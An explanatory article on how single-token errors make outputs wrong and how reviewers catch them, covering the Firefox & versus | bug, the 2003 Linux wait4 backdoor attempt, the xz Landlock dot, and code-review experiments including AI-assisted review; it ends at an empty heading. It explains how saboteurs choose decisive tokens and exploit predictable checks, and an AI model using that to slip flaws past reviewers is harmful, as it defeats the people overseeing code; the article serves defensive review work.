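# Catching single-token errors that decide whether an output is correct

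## What it means for one token to decide correctness

A single-token error is a mistake in one small unit of a text, such as an operator in a program, a digit in a calculation or a comma in a contract, that makes the whole text wrong even if everything else is correct. Such errors are hard to catch because the wrong version looks almost exactly like the right one and usually follows the rules of grammar or syntax. Reviewers look for them by comparing versions, reading the text, running the code and, increasingly, asking a language model to read the text.

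A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It is often a word, and sometimes part of a word, a digit or a symbol. When checking an output, a single character can also count as a token. A token is decisive if changing it makes a correct output incorrect, or the reverse.

### One operator in Firefox

On 19 January 2026, a change to the Firefox source code mistakenly used the operator `&` (AND) instead of `|` (OR). The line was in code that manages memory for WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs inside web pages. An independent researcher, Erge, reported the flaw on 3 February. Xcitium's *How a Single-Character Typo Created a Firefox 0-Day RCE* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, repaired it on 9 February and paid a bounty two days later. Penligent's *Why this Firefox “0-day” matters even if you don’t run Nightly* gives the same dates for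 the mistake and the repair, drawing on Mozilla's commits (the recorded changes to the source code) and Erge's write-up of 4 February. Only Firefox 149 Nightly, a test version, contained the flaw.

OR and AND both work on the binary digits of a number. The code had to mark a memory address by setting its last bit to 1. Addresses of this kind are multiples of eight, so their last bit is always 0. OR with 1 sets that bit and leaves the others unchanged, so 1000 becomes 1001. AND with 1 clears every bit except the last, which is already 0, so the result is always 0. Firefox therefore stored a zero instead of the marked address.

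The zero did damage because of how Firefox stores arrays. An array's data sits either directly behind the array object or in a separate block, with a header word in front. Another line of code checks the last bit of that word to tell which arrangement is used, and 0 means the first. A Firefox developer, bvisness, had earlier pointed out in *Remove the data header from wasm GC inline array allocations* that the header "only ever stores a single meaningful bit". The typo got that bit wrong, so Firefox treated separate blocks as data stored with the object, failed to update its references when the data moved, and kept using memory it had already freed. Xcitium reports that Erge demonstrated a takeover of the whole system. Penligent is more cautious and treats control of the browser's page-rendering process as the first step of an attack.

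`& 1` is not suspicious in itself, since it is correct in the line that reads the header and wrong only in the line that writes it. A compiler accepts both. The programmer had even put the right instruction in a comment directly above the faulty line: "Store the forwarding word, with bit 0 set." Penligent suggests that the comment made the error harder to notice, because a reviewer who has just read it sees the `|` that ought to be there. This is a plausible guess, but Penligent offers no testimony from reviewers. An illustration in Xcitium's article gives it some accidental support by labeling `&` as the secure operator and `|` as the vulnerable one, although the text beside it has them the right way round.

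### The vocabulary of checking

The diff of Mozilla's repair, a display of what changed between the two versions of the code, shows the replaced operator and one new line. The new line is an assertion, a statement that the program tests as it runs. It checks that the address ends in 0 before the code marks it. The assertion is a sensible precaution, but it would have passed with the typo in place, because it tests the original address and not the word that the code stores.

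If we ignore the assertion, the faulty line and its repair form a minimal pair, meaning two versions that differ in one small place, one correct and one not. Minimal pairs are useful for testing reviewers. A reviewer who rejects the bad version may have done so for any number of reasons, but one who also accepts the good version has probably responded to the difference.

To make such tests, researchers plant errors and record where each one is. If a tool automatically makes one small edit to see whether a check detects it, programmers call the altered copy a mutant. A backdoor is also a deliberate flaw, but reviewers have no record of where it is, and its purpose is to give someone hidden access or control, as in a 2003 attempt on the Linux kernel.

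A reviewer can miss real errors or report errors that do not exist, which are called false alarms. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real errors. Suppose an AI reviewer (a language model that reads an output and reports problems in it) checks a set of programs containing 10 errors and makes 12 reports, of which 8 are correct. Its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%, and the other 4 reports are false alarms.

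Precision and recall each mean little alone. If a 2,000-token output contains one wrong token, a reviewer who flags every token has perfect recall but a precision of 0.05%. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common real errors are among the items under review.

### Sensitivity

Theoretical computer science has an exact notion for how much hangs on single positions. Take a function $f$ that reads a string $x$ of $n$ bits and returns 0 or 1. Write $x^{(i)}$ for the same string with bit $i$ flipped. The sensitivity of $f$ at $x$ is the number of positions where a flip changes the answer:

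$$s(f,x) = |\{\, i : f(x^{(i)}) \neq f(x) \,\}|$$

Parity is the extreme case. It returns 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, so flipping any bit changes the answer, and the sensitivity is $n$ for every input. The sign of a product works the same way. If one of ten nonzero numbers has the wrong sign, their product does too. A second sign error cancels the first, so the product has the correct sign even though the working is wrong.

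The majority function returns whichever value most of the bits have. If five people vote four to one, no single voter can change the outcome by switching, so the sensitivity is 0. If they vote three to two, any of the three on the winning side can change it, so the sensitivity is 3. One-vote splits become rarer as the number of bits grows. With 2,001 bits, only about 3.6% of all inputs split 1,001 to 1,000, and for the rest, changing any single bit leaves the output the same.

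The Firefox line that reads the header checks only one bit of a word that can be 64 bits long, so its sensitivity is exactly 1 for every word. A copying error in any other bit would not change the result.

To apply the idea to programs or contracts, let $f$ be the verdict "correct" or "incorrect". A bit has only one possible replacement but a token has many, so it makes sense to count a position as sensitive if at least one replacement flips the verdict. Nobody can compute this directly for an output of realistic size. An output with 2,000 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 200 million single-token variants, and someone would have to judge each one. Some positions are nearly always sensitive, and others plainly are not, such as most words in a program's comments.

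As a rough model, suppose that 300 positions in an output are decisive and that the output is correct only if all 300 are right. This is the logical AND of 300 facts of the form "this token is right". While every token is right, the sensitivity is 300, because a change at any of the 300 positions would break the output. After one mistake it drops to 1, because only repairing that token helps. After two mistakes it is 0, and a reviewer who finds and fixes one of them still has an incorrect output. So finding one error is little reason to stop looking. The model is too strict for real texts, where a mistake can sometimes be fixed in several places and two mistakes occasionally cancel, but for most code and arithmetic it seems closer to the truth than the majority function.

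The number of decisive positions depends partly on how the code is designed. Penligent recommends that programmers call named helpers such as `TagPtr` and `IsTagged` instead of writing `| 1` and `& 1` by hand. Each operator then appears only in its helper, where someone can check it carefully once, and a mistyped helper name will usually fail to compile.

### Why averages and spot checks fail

Take an output of 2,000 tokens with one decisive error. Token by token it is 99.95% right. As a whole it is wrong.

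An average over tokens can even rank outputs in the wrong order. A program with 20 misspelled words in its comments is 99% right by the same count and runs correctly, yet it scores below the broken one. The average measures how much of the text is right, which is reasonable for an essay or a rough translation. A reviewer learns very little from it when a text has decisive tokens, because it gives every token the same weight even though the decisive ones matter far more to whether the text is correct.

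High accuracy per token also makes a correct output less likely than it might seem. If all 2,000 tokens in an output were decisive and each had an independent 99.95% chance of being right, the whole output would be right with probability $0.9995^{2000}$, or about 37%. For 99% of outputs to be right, the error rate would have to be about one in 200,000 tokens. These figures overstate the problem, because real errors are not independent and real outputs contain many positions where an error would be harmless. Still, at a given average accuracy, an output is less likely to be correct the more tokens it has that must all be right.

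Spot checks have a related weakness. A reviewer who examines 200 of the 2,000 tokens, chosen at random, has a 10% chance of including the wrong one. If reviewers recognise the error only half the time they see it, the chance of catching it falls to 5%.

If 100 errors were scattered through the same output, the same check of 200 tokens would include ten of them on average, and the chance of including none would be about 1 in 50,000. Spot checks are an efficient way to find out whether errors are common. A reviewer needs to look at only 58 tokens to be 95% sure of encountering at least one of the 100 errors. If the output has only one error, the same certainty requires looking at 1,900 tokens, which is nearly the whole text.

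If ten reviewers each draw their own random 200 tokens, the chance that at least one of them sees the error is 65%, because their samples overlap, compared with 100% if they divide the text between them. Even a reviewer who sees the wrong token may not recognize it, because a token is often wrong only in relation to something else. The Firefox operator was wrong in relation to a comment one line up and to another piece of code that read the header. A reviewer who drew that `&` in a sample and saw nothing around it would have had no reason to flag it.

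Automated tests can be spot checks too, because each one runs a program on particular inputs and in particular states. The Firefox operator caused harm only when the memory manager moved an array that optimised code was still using. Penligent points out that unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, cannot easily force that combination.

### Accident or intent, with or without a trusted copy

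The Firefox typo was an accident, as far as anyone has reported. The diff alone could not show this, since a deliberate `&` looks the same as a careless one. Accidental errors occur all over a text, many of them at positions that do not matter, but someone who wants to cause harm has reason to choose a position that decides correctness. A low overall error rate therefore gives little reassurance against sabotage.

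Sampling is also less reliable against deliberate errors if the author can predict what will be checked. The 10% figure holds for both accidental and deliberate errors if the reviewer draws the sample at random after the author has finished. It does not hold if the reviewer follows a fixed routine that the author knows, such as always checking the first page and the totals. Checking against a list of past mistakes has the same weakness. Penligent proposes an automatic warning whenever code stores the result of `& 1` on an address, which is a reasonable guard against somebody accidentally repeating the Firefox mistake, but there is no reason to expect an attacker to repeat it.

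A trusted earlier version helps more than anything else in catching a single-token error. If a new copy of a 2,000-token text is supposed to be identical to a trusted one, a diff will show a single altered token with certainty, whereas the random sample had a one in ten chance of catching it. The checker hardly needs to know what the writer intended, because any difference is an error.

Often, though, the new version is supposed to differ from the old one. Firefox had a full history of earlier versions, but the mistake was introduced during a routine restructuring of the code, in a line that the developer meant to change. A diff could show reviewers that line, but they still had to judge whether it was correct. According to Xcitium, it passed the initial reviews.

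A program that a language model has just written has no earlier version, and neither does a first calculation, so the reviewer has to judge them against their purpose, meaning what the program should do or what the numbers should add up to. Sometimes people disagree even about the purpose, as when two companies sign a contract and then dispute what one of its commas means.

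## Comparing an output with a trusted version

A checker who has a trusted earlier version can use a computer to find the changes and then judge only those. The comparison takes a fraction of a second, even for long texts.

### Diffs

A diff program treats each text as a list of lines. The classic form looks for the longest series of lines that both texts contain in the same order, and prints the remaining lines as removed or added. A line with one changed character therefore appears twice, with a minus sign before the old line and a plus sign before the new one. Many tools then compare the two lines character by character and highlight the difference.

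A reviewer comparing an output with a trusted version only has to judge the differences, however long the text is. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had millions of lines of source code in 2003, but the diff that exposed a backdoor attempt that year was two lines long.

Large diffs are harder to check because one wrong character can sit among hundreds of harmless changes. Sometimes a program can filter out the harmless ones. In 2024 Lasse Collin, who maintains the compression program xz, had to recheck more than a year of changes to it. One group of changes had replaced an old style of quotation mark throughout the project. Collin's review notes, on the website of Tukaani, the project behind xz, give a short command for checking these changes. It makes the same replacement in all the old lines, combines them with the new lines, and discards every line that now has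 a match. Any line left over reflects some other change. The command ignores the order of the lines, so it would miss two lines that had swapped places, but it would normally reveal a single altered character.

Someone still has to read the remaining differences, and people do not always read diffs well. Some characters are invisible or look just like others, though several code editors and hosting sites now flag them.

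### Hashes, signatures and rebuilt programs

A diff needs both texts in full, but a cryptographic hash lets a checker compare them using a short number called a digest. A fixed procedure computes the digest from the whole text. SHA-256, a widely used procedure, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. According to NIST's *FIPS PUB 180*, the US standard for such procedures, any change to a message gives a different digest "with a very high probability". If digests behave like random numbers, an altered text has a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of keeping the same SHA-256 digest, or roughly 1 in $10^{77}$.

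The check digit at the end of an account number works on a similar principle, but it is only one digit long, so anyone can find a second number that fits it. The standard describes finding two messages with the same digest as computationally infeasible, which is why a hash also protects against deliberate changes. Matching digests establish that two texts are identical. If the digests differ, the checker knows that something changed but needs a diff to find out what and where. The trusted digest has to be kept out of an intruder's reach, since someone who can replace a file can often replace a digest stored next to it.

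In a signed commit, the developer signs the change with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. In Git, the most common system for keeping the history of source code, each commit's identifier is a hash that covers the previous commit's identifier, so altering an old commit changes every later identifier. Neither the signature nor the hash shows that the signer read the change carefully or is honest.

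Most people run compiled programs rather than source code. A compiled program is practically unreadable, so a checker who has approved the source cannot tell by looking whether the program was made from it. The checker can instead compile the source again and compare the result with the published program. In *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, Russ Cox, who led the development of the programming language Go for more than a decade, explains that two honest builds can differ because the current time, the computer's name or the name of a temporary folder can easily end up in the compiled file. A build is reproducible if the same source always gives the same bits. Cox reports that Go's own tools now meet this standard whether someone builds them on Linux, Windows or a Mac.

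A matching rebuild shows that the program came from the source, but not that the source is correct. Rebuilding the Firefox test version from its source would have reproduced the mistaken `&`.

### The Linux backdoor attempt of 2003

In 2003 the developers of the Linux kernel kept the main copy of its source code in BitKeeper, a system from Larry McVoy's company BitMover. Some developers refused to use it, so in March McVoy (2003), in *BK->CVS (real time mirror)*, announced a second copy for them in an older system called CVS. Changes passed only from BitKeeper to CVS. In August several people found problems with the CVS copy. McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem (fixed)*, confirmed that some files were out of date and described a new validation step that ran a diff on the two versions.

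In *BK2CVS problem*, posted to the kernel's mailing list on 5 November, McVoy (2003) reported that somebody had modified the CVS copy directly. One file's history had three new entries dated 4 November, all under the login of David Miller, a kernel developer. The first entry added two lines. The second deleted 58 lines, and the third put 58 back, with a comment about having worked on the wrong file. Miller denied making any of them. All three lacked the pointer that BitMover's software attached to each entry to link it to the original change in BitKeeper. McVoy wrote, "It's not a big deal, we catch stuff like this", and had already restored the file.

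Accounts differ on how the change was first noticed. LWN's *The upcoming security fight*, a news report from the same month, credits the missing pointers, which made the changes stand out "immediately". Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, written ten years later, similarly says that McVoy noticed a change without a record of approval. McVoy's own explanation, sent to the list that night, credits a checksum comparison. After each export, BitMover computed checksums (short numbers that serve the same purpose as a digest) for the public copy and for its own internal one. A scheduled job compared them every night and sent an email if they differed, and McVoy wrote that this was "what caught this difference". He ran the system, so his account is probably the right one. The missing pointers then showed that the change had never gone through BitKeeper. At that point, nobody on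 the list had worked out what the two lines did, and McVoy spent part of the day checking whether a bug in his export software was to blame.

Matthew Dharm, another developer, then asked "out of curiosity" what the changed lines were. At 22:23 UTC McVoy posted a diff with the two versions labelled GOOD and BAD. The new lines looked like a routine error check in `wait4`, a function that a program calls to wait for another one to finish. The condition included `current->uid = 0`. User number 0 is root, the account with full control of the machine. In C, `=` assigns a value and `==` compares two values, so the line made the current user root instead of checking whether the user was already root. Any program that called `wait4` with one unusual pair of options would have gained full control of the machine.

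Ten minutes after the diff appeared, Zwane Mwaikambo wrote, "That looks odd." At 22:48 Chad Kitching asked whether the change was an attempt to put a backdoor in the kernel. Three minutes later Andries Brouwer answered Mwaikambo, "Not if you hope to get root." At 23:03 McVoy replied to Kitching, "Good eyes, I missed that."

McVoy knew the lines were illegitimate, had labelled them BAD himself, and was looking at them in isolation, but he still did not see what they did. Jones (2003), in *How a backdoor in the Linux kernel was thwarted, from RISKS*, counts at least two very experienced programmers who saw "just slightly odd code". The second is presumably Mwaikambo, though it is less clear that he missed what the lines did. He wrote at 22:53 that he had really meant "that looks like fun", but by then two others had explained the line.

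Kitching had also noticed that the supposed error check was useless, because the next line of the file overwrote its result. A reader could have noticed this without spotting the equals sign. With a second equals sign, the added lines would have done nothing. A mechanical rule against assignments inside conditions would also have caught the error. Douglas Jones, writing about voting machines, pointed out that the standards for their software banned such assignments and that existing tools were good at finding them. However, he expected a skilled attacker to follow such rules.

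The participants disagreed about whether the lines could have reached an official release. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, said they could not have, because changes reached him by email or through BitKeeper, and BitKeeper users did not work from the CVS copy. McVoy thought a CVS user could have unknowingly sent in a patch that included the two lines. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, saw a possible risk for any Linux distributor that built from the CVS copy. Torvalds said that emailed changes to core files would "definitely get a read-through". A read-through might not have caught the problem, since McVoy had just missed it in a diff that contained nothing else. But Torvalds also required an explanation for such changes, and a patch on another subject would have needed a reason to touch `wait4`.

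Torvalds's claim about BitKeeper itself was better supported. The public BitKeeper copy was a replica of the one on his own machine, and BitKeeper would not send updates to a copy with unrecognized changes. If someone had altered the public copy, his next update would have failed, and he would have noticed.

Ts'o used the episode to argue for digital signatures on every change, which he had been requesting from McVoy for years. His main worry was a forged email that seemed to come from a trusted developer and carried a small harmful change. Signatures would let anyone verify at any time who had made a change, without relying on Torvalds alone. McVoy agreed to add them. In *kernel.bkbits.net off the air*, McVoy (2003) reported that he had shut down the server so that someone could examine its disk. According to Princeton CITP, nobody had identified the culprit by 2013.

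### The dot in xz

The comparison exposed that the Linux intruder had bypassed the normal process, but a harmful change to xz on 26 February 2024 went through it. The change concerned Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files. One of xz's build files compiles a small test program to check whether the computer supports Landlock, and the change added a line containing only a dot to that program. The dot stopped the test program from compiling, so xz built from this file always lacked the Landlock protection.

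In a message to the oss-security mailing list, sjw (2024) explained that the failure produced no error message unless the person building xz had explicitly demanded Landlock protection. A contributor to the discussion *Sourceware mitigating and preventing the next xz-backdoor* points out that failing to compile is an acceptable result for the test program, which is supposed to fail on computers without Landlock. The damage was probably small, because only version 5.6.1 contained the dot and sjw knew of no Linux distribution that used this build file.

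Velvindron (2024), in another message to the list, traced the line to Jia Tan, the name of a contributor who had been able to make changes directly since December 2022 and had become a maintainer alongside Collin. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) adds that the project's history lists Collin as the person who committed the change. Cox thinks it more likely that Collin missed the dot than that someone forged his name, and Collin's review notes mention no signs of forged committers. The change therefore had a trusted author, probably a second maintainer's approval, and the sensible stated purpose of making the Landlock test stricter.

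The developers had not signed their commits, but signatures would hardly have helped. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirms in *xz backdoor* that Tan created and signed the release files for 5.6.1. Those signatures were genuine, and they later let people separate Tan's releases from Collin's.

The diff showed the dot as one of 22 new lines in that file, where a reader would expect an empty line. The dot stayed there for 33 days. People found it only after a much more serious flaw in xz led them to reread Tan's changes. The repair of 30 March replaced the dot with an empty line, and Collin (2024), in *CMake*, described the effect of the sabotaged test: "It never enabled it." A stray dot could also be a typo, so Collin's word "sabotaged" depends on what else Tan had done.

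Comparison can show that something changed and, if there are reliable records, whether someone with the authority to do so approved it, but not whether the change is right. BitMover's nightly check would still have reported the two lines in `wait4` if they had contained the second equals sign and been harmless. A checker can reject an unauthorized change without understanding it, as McVoy did when he restored the file, but has to judge an authorized change on its content. In xz that meant noticing the dot, and in Firefox it meant noticing that `&` was the wrong operator.

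### When there is nothing to compare

If an output is entirely new, a diff marks every line as added, which does not help locate an error. Hashing the output can still reveal later changes to it. The Go project keeps a database with the SHA-256 digest of every version of every public Go module (a package of reusable code). When the database has no entry for a version, it fetches the code and stores the digest of whatever it receives. Cox calls this "trust on first use" and stresses that it does not make the code trustworthy, but it does ensure that everyone who downloads that version later gets the same code, so a careful review of one copy is valid for all of them.

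Parts of a new output may also have trusted originals. A programmer can compare a copied function with its source, and a lawyer can compare a standard clause with the firm's template. When a language model revises an existing file, a diff shows whether it altered anything outside the passage the user wanted changed. Someone has to read or run the rest of the output.

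## What human code reviewers catch and miss

Most software teams have a second developer read each change before it joins the main program, a practice called code review. The reviewer usually works from a diff and leaves comments next to doubtful lines. To test how well this works, researchers plant errors in a change and count how many reviewers report them. In three such experiments, each with more than 100 participants, between 3% and 65% of reviewers found a given error without a hint, depending on the error and its location.

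### One missing character

In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 52 of 106 participants (49%) reported a planted error of a single character. The program gave customers a discount according to their membership level. A comment promised 10% to levels 2 to 4, but the code below it checked for levels above 2 (`> 2`) instead of 2 and above (`>= 2`). Reviewers could spot the mistake from the comment and that line alone. The change they reviewed had five files of 44 to 63 lines each, and nobody told them it contained errors.

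Another file lacked a `break`, the instruction that stops a program from continuing into the next of several alternatives, and 50 participants noticed. Only 26 found both errors, and 30 found neither.

Each participant saw one of the faulty files first and the other last. When the file with the wrong operator came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found the error, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. For the missing `break`, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample this size. The paper reports the first result as 64% lower odds of finding the error when the file came last. Odds are the ratio of hits to misses, which was 34 to 22 when the file came first and 18 to 32 when it came last. The probability of finding the error fell by about 40%.

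Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Perhaps their attention faded, or the earlier files had used up their working memory. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. About three quarters of the participants said afterwards that a file's position had made no difference to them.

Finding every error in a program is much harder than finding one. In a study published in 2013, 30 developers were hired to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), and none found all seven. A reviewer with an even chance of catching each flaw would find all seven only once in 128 attempts, so this result is weak evidence that the developers reviewed poorly. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between them may have come from willingness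 to report possible flaws rather than skill.

### Reviewers find what they look for

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave each of 146 participants one of two versions of a program that manages employees' vacations. Neither version checked what users typed in. One put the user's text straight into a database command, the textbook flaw that allows SQL injection attacks. The other let an employee buy a negative number of vacation days, so the company would pay the employee. In the first review, 52 of 80 people (65%) found the SQL injection flaw and 14 of 66 (21%) found the vacation-days flaw.

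The researchers attribute the difference to how well known the database attack is, and one participant called that flaw "literally school example". The flaws also differ in that the dangerous database command is visible in the code, whereas the other flaw is a missing check, so a reviewer has to think of the negative number unprompted.

Everyone then learned that the program had a vulnerability, though not what kind, and those who had missed it could look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the database flaw found it (46%), as did 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number (13%). The other 60 never found theirs. No group reread the code without a warning, so the second reading may account for some of the gain, but probably not all of it. The program also contained an ordinary logic error, and none of the 70 people who missed it the first time reported it in the second review.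 Some of them had already found the vulnerability and had no reason to reread, but the others were apparently looking for little besides a security flaw. Eight reviewers who missed the negative number said they had mistaken the logic error for the vulnerability.

A later experiment avoids the problem of the second reading by giving separate groups different instructions. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) had 150 people review 160 lines of code for registering users. The code had two flaws. One depended on a single word, `"MD5"`, which names the outdated hash function the program used to protect passwords. The other could write users' private data to an error log. One group got no special instruction, and three were asked to look for security problems. Two of those three also got a checklist, and the shorter checklist contained only items relevant to this code.

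| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the outdated hash | Found the leak to the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 7 (21%) | 1 (3%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 25 (61%) | 19 (46%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 20 (57%) | 16 (46%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 28 (68%) | 19 (46%) |

According to the paper, the one-sentence instruction made reviewers "eight times more likely" to detect a vulnerability, but this figure is again a ratio of odds. Of the 117 reviewers who received the instruction, 84 (72%) found at least one flaw, compared with 8 of the 33 who did not receive it (24%). Instructed reviewers were therefore three times as likely to find a flaw.

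The checklists added no statistically significant benefit. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but a checklist written for this specific code should have had a larger effect if checklists were the solution. Part of the reason may be that a checklist item helps only reviewers who know how to judge it. Uninstructed reviewers who missed a flaw often said they had focused on other things, such as the structure of the code. When reviewers who had the instruction but no checklist missed MD5, it was usually because they did not know enough about it.

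*Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* describes an experiment in which researchers primed 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in one of three roles before a code review. The priming made no significant difference to the reviews.

The 2013 team found that more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and in the experiment with the discount, years of programming or reviewing did not predict who would find either error. Recent habits may matter more than experience. In the vacation experiment, people who often reviewed code, or who thought about security when writing their own, were more likely to find the vulnerability in the first review.

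### What slips through in real projects

Nobody knows how many errors reviewers miss in real projects, so researchers trace errors found later back to the reviews that missed them. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, did this for Chromium OS, an operating system. They searched 404,878 reviews for comments containing security-related words and confirmed that 516 of those reviews had caught a security flaw. They then traced later security fixes back to 374 reviews that had missed one.

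The two groups come from separate searches, so 516 and 374 can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The kinds of flaw in each group are more informative. Reviewers caught all 53 uses in the sample of functions known to be dangerous. They also caught 71 failures to release memory or other resources and missed only 4. But they caught only 3 cases where a program kept using something after releasing it, as Firefox did because of the wrong `&`, and missed 62. They caught 9 missing input checks and missed 72.

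Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch problems visible in a few lines and to miss those they could find only by running the code or understanding distant parts of it. That seems right, although their search method probably exaggerates the contrast. The list of search words includes the names of dangerous functions such as `strcpy`, so the search easily finds reviews in which someone objected to one, but the list has no category for missing input checks.

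Reviewers were more likely to miss flaws when a change touched more directories and, surprisingly, when they had done more reviews, perhaps because experienced reviewers get harder changes. Adding reviewers made no significant difference. In the Chromium web browser, a related project, files reviewed by more developers were more likely to turn out vulnerable, after controlling for file size. Files were less likely to turn out vulnerable if their reviewers had previously worked on reviews of security fixes.

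File position matters less in project histories than it did in the experiment. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) with more than one file. Later bug fixes involved 56.7% of the files listed first and 61.5% of those listed 30th. This is a loose measure of missed errors, since it counts more than half of all files as buggy. However, reviewers clearly gave each file less attention in larger pull requests. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file would receive any comment by 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, perhaps because difficult files tend to have both more comments and more bugs.

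Even when a reviewer reports an error, the developers may not fix it. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, studied 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and PHP, a programming language for websites. Reviewers raised security concerns in 35 of the 40 categories in a standard list. Developers tried to fix the problem in only 39% to 41% of cases. In another 30% to 36%, they acknowledged the concern but left the code under review unchanged because they meant to fix it in a separate change or could not agree on a solution. They dismissed other concerns after discussion. In 6% to 9% of cases, someone merged the change before the concern was resolved.

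Reviewers' security concerns also did not match the projects' known vulnerabilities very well. Memory and resource errors accounted for 17% to 29% of those vulnerabilities but only 4% to 9% of the concerns.

### How common one-line bugs are

Some real bugs can be fixed by changing or adding a single token. *Can we learn from developer mistakes?* (2022) gives examples from Python projects in which the programmer changed `!=` to `==`, replaced a wrong variable name, or added a missing `not`. The larger counts cover a wider class, bugs fixed by changing one statement. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (Karampatsis, 2019) collected 153,652 such fixes from 1,000 Java projects. About a third matched one of 16 common patterns, and these occurred about once per 1,600 to 2,500 lines of code.

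That figure divides all the fixes in a project's history by the size of its latest version. A project with 100,000 lines would have had about 40 to 60 of these pattern bugs over its lifetime, but far fewer at any one moment. At that rate, a 200-line change would contain one about 8% to 12% of the time. The true rate could be lower, because projects rewrite a lot of code, or higher, because nobody has found all the bugs. Either way, most changes a reviewer reads probably contain no such bug.

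One-line bugs are a large minority of bugs. *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code* (2021) reports a survey of 102 programmers, 36.2% of whom had fixed a recent bug by changing a single statement.

Some single-token errors survive for months. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) cites research in which programmers fixed their own pattern bugs after a median of 4 days, while bugs fixed by somebody else took 136 days. It reports that the original author fixed 40% of the bugs. *The Dangers of Non-Self-Fixed Architecture Technical Debt and Its Impact on Time-to-Fix* (2026) cites a figure that implies about 56%, but also reports that authors were much faster. Authors often notice a slip while the code is still fresh in their minds, which leaves other people with the bugs the author overlooked, so the difference in speed doesn't mean that authors are better reviewers.

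### Rare errors

Reviewers may miss more errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images miss rare targets far more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also cites rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though real X-ray images are difficult for other reasons too.

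One explanation is that people who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyze the effect as this kind of shift in the searcher's criterion in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured drifting attention in 60 people who searched for common or rare targets, and attribute the effect to that instead. Both could happen to a reviewer who has just read 30 correct changes in a row.

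There is some reason to expect the effect in code review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older vigilance experiments used signals that soon disappeared, whereas a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. Code also stays in view until the reviewer moves on. Researchers have found the effect with letters, road hazards, luggage and mammograms, so it does not depend on one kind of picture.

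Baggage screeners know roughly what a weapon looks like, but code reviewers often don't know what error they are looking for, and can look straight at a `>` without realizing that it should be `>=`. Reviewers also comment on names, style and design, so they seldom go long without finding something to report. Rarity probably makes them miss more decisive tokens, but the jump from 7% to 30% was measured in visual search and should not be applied to code.

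The review experiments cannot show how well reviewers catch errors in everyday work, because each participant read only one program and it always contained errors. Reviewers who see mostly correct code might do worse than these participants. They might also do better, because they know their own projects and, as Braz and colleagues acknowledge, people pay closer attention when more is at stake.

### Reviewing with AI suggestions

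An AI reviewer's comments affect where a person looks, so they help only if they point to the right place. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarizes a controlled experiment in which expert developers worked with reviews written by a language model. The reviews redirected the experts' attention, and the experts found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. They also didn't save time or feel more confident.

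This result is consistent with the worry that suggestions narrow a reviewer's search, but it is weak evidence of harm because the summary mentions no drop in the number of serious problems found. The finding is still discouraging for single-token errors, because an extra list of minor problems doesn't correct a program with one wrong operator, and reading the list takes time.

Comments from people do not always narrow what other reviewers look for. Fregnan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Spadini and others showed reviewers a comment about one bug to test whether they would then overlook other kinds. The reviewers did not, and the comment reminded them of a kind of bug that developers usually neglect. A complete AI review may have a different effect because it looks as if someone has already checked the whole change, but that is a guess.

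Knowing that an AI wrote the code can also change what reviewers look for. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), participants who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors in code labeled as AI-written and paid more attention to readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less expected more logical errors. A wrong decisive token is usually a logical error, so the more trusting participants were shifting their attention away from this kind of mistake. Their overall way of reviewing remained similar, however, and it is unclear whether they missed more errors.

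*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a trial of two versions of a tool at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One showed an AI review at the start, and the other answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference is not evidence that they caught more errors, and the version they preferred gives them the AI's opinion before they have formed their own. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgment too readily, among the questions about AI-written changes that need controlled studies.

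### What a reviewer can do

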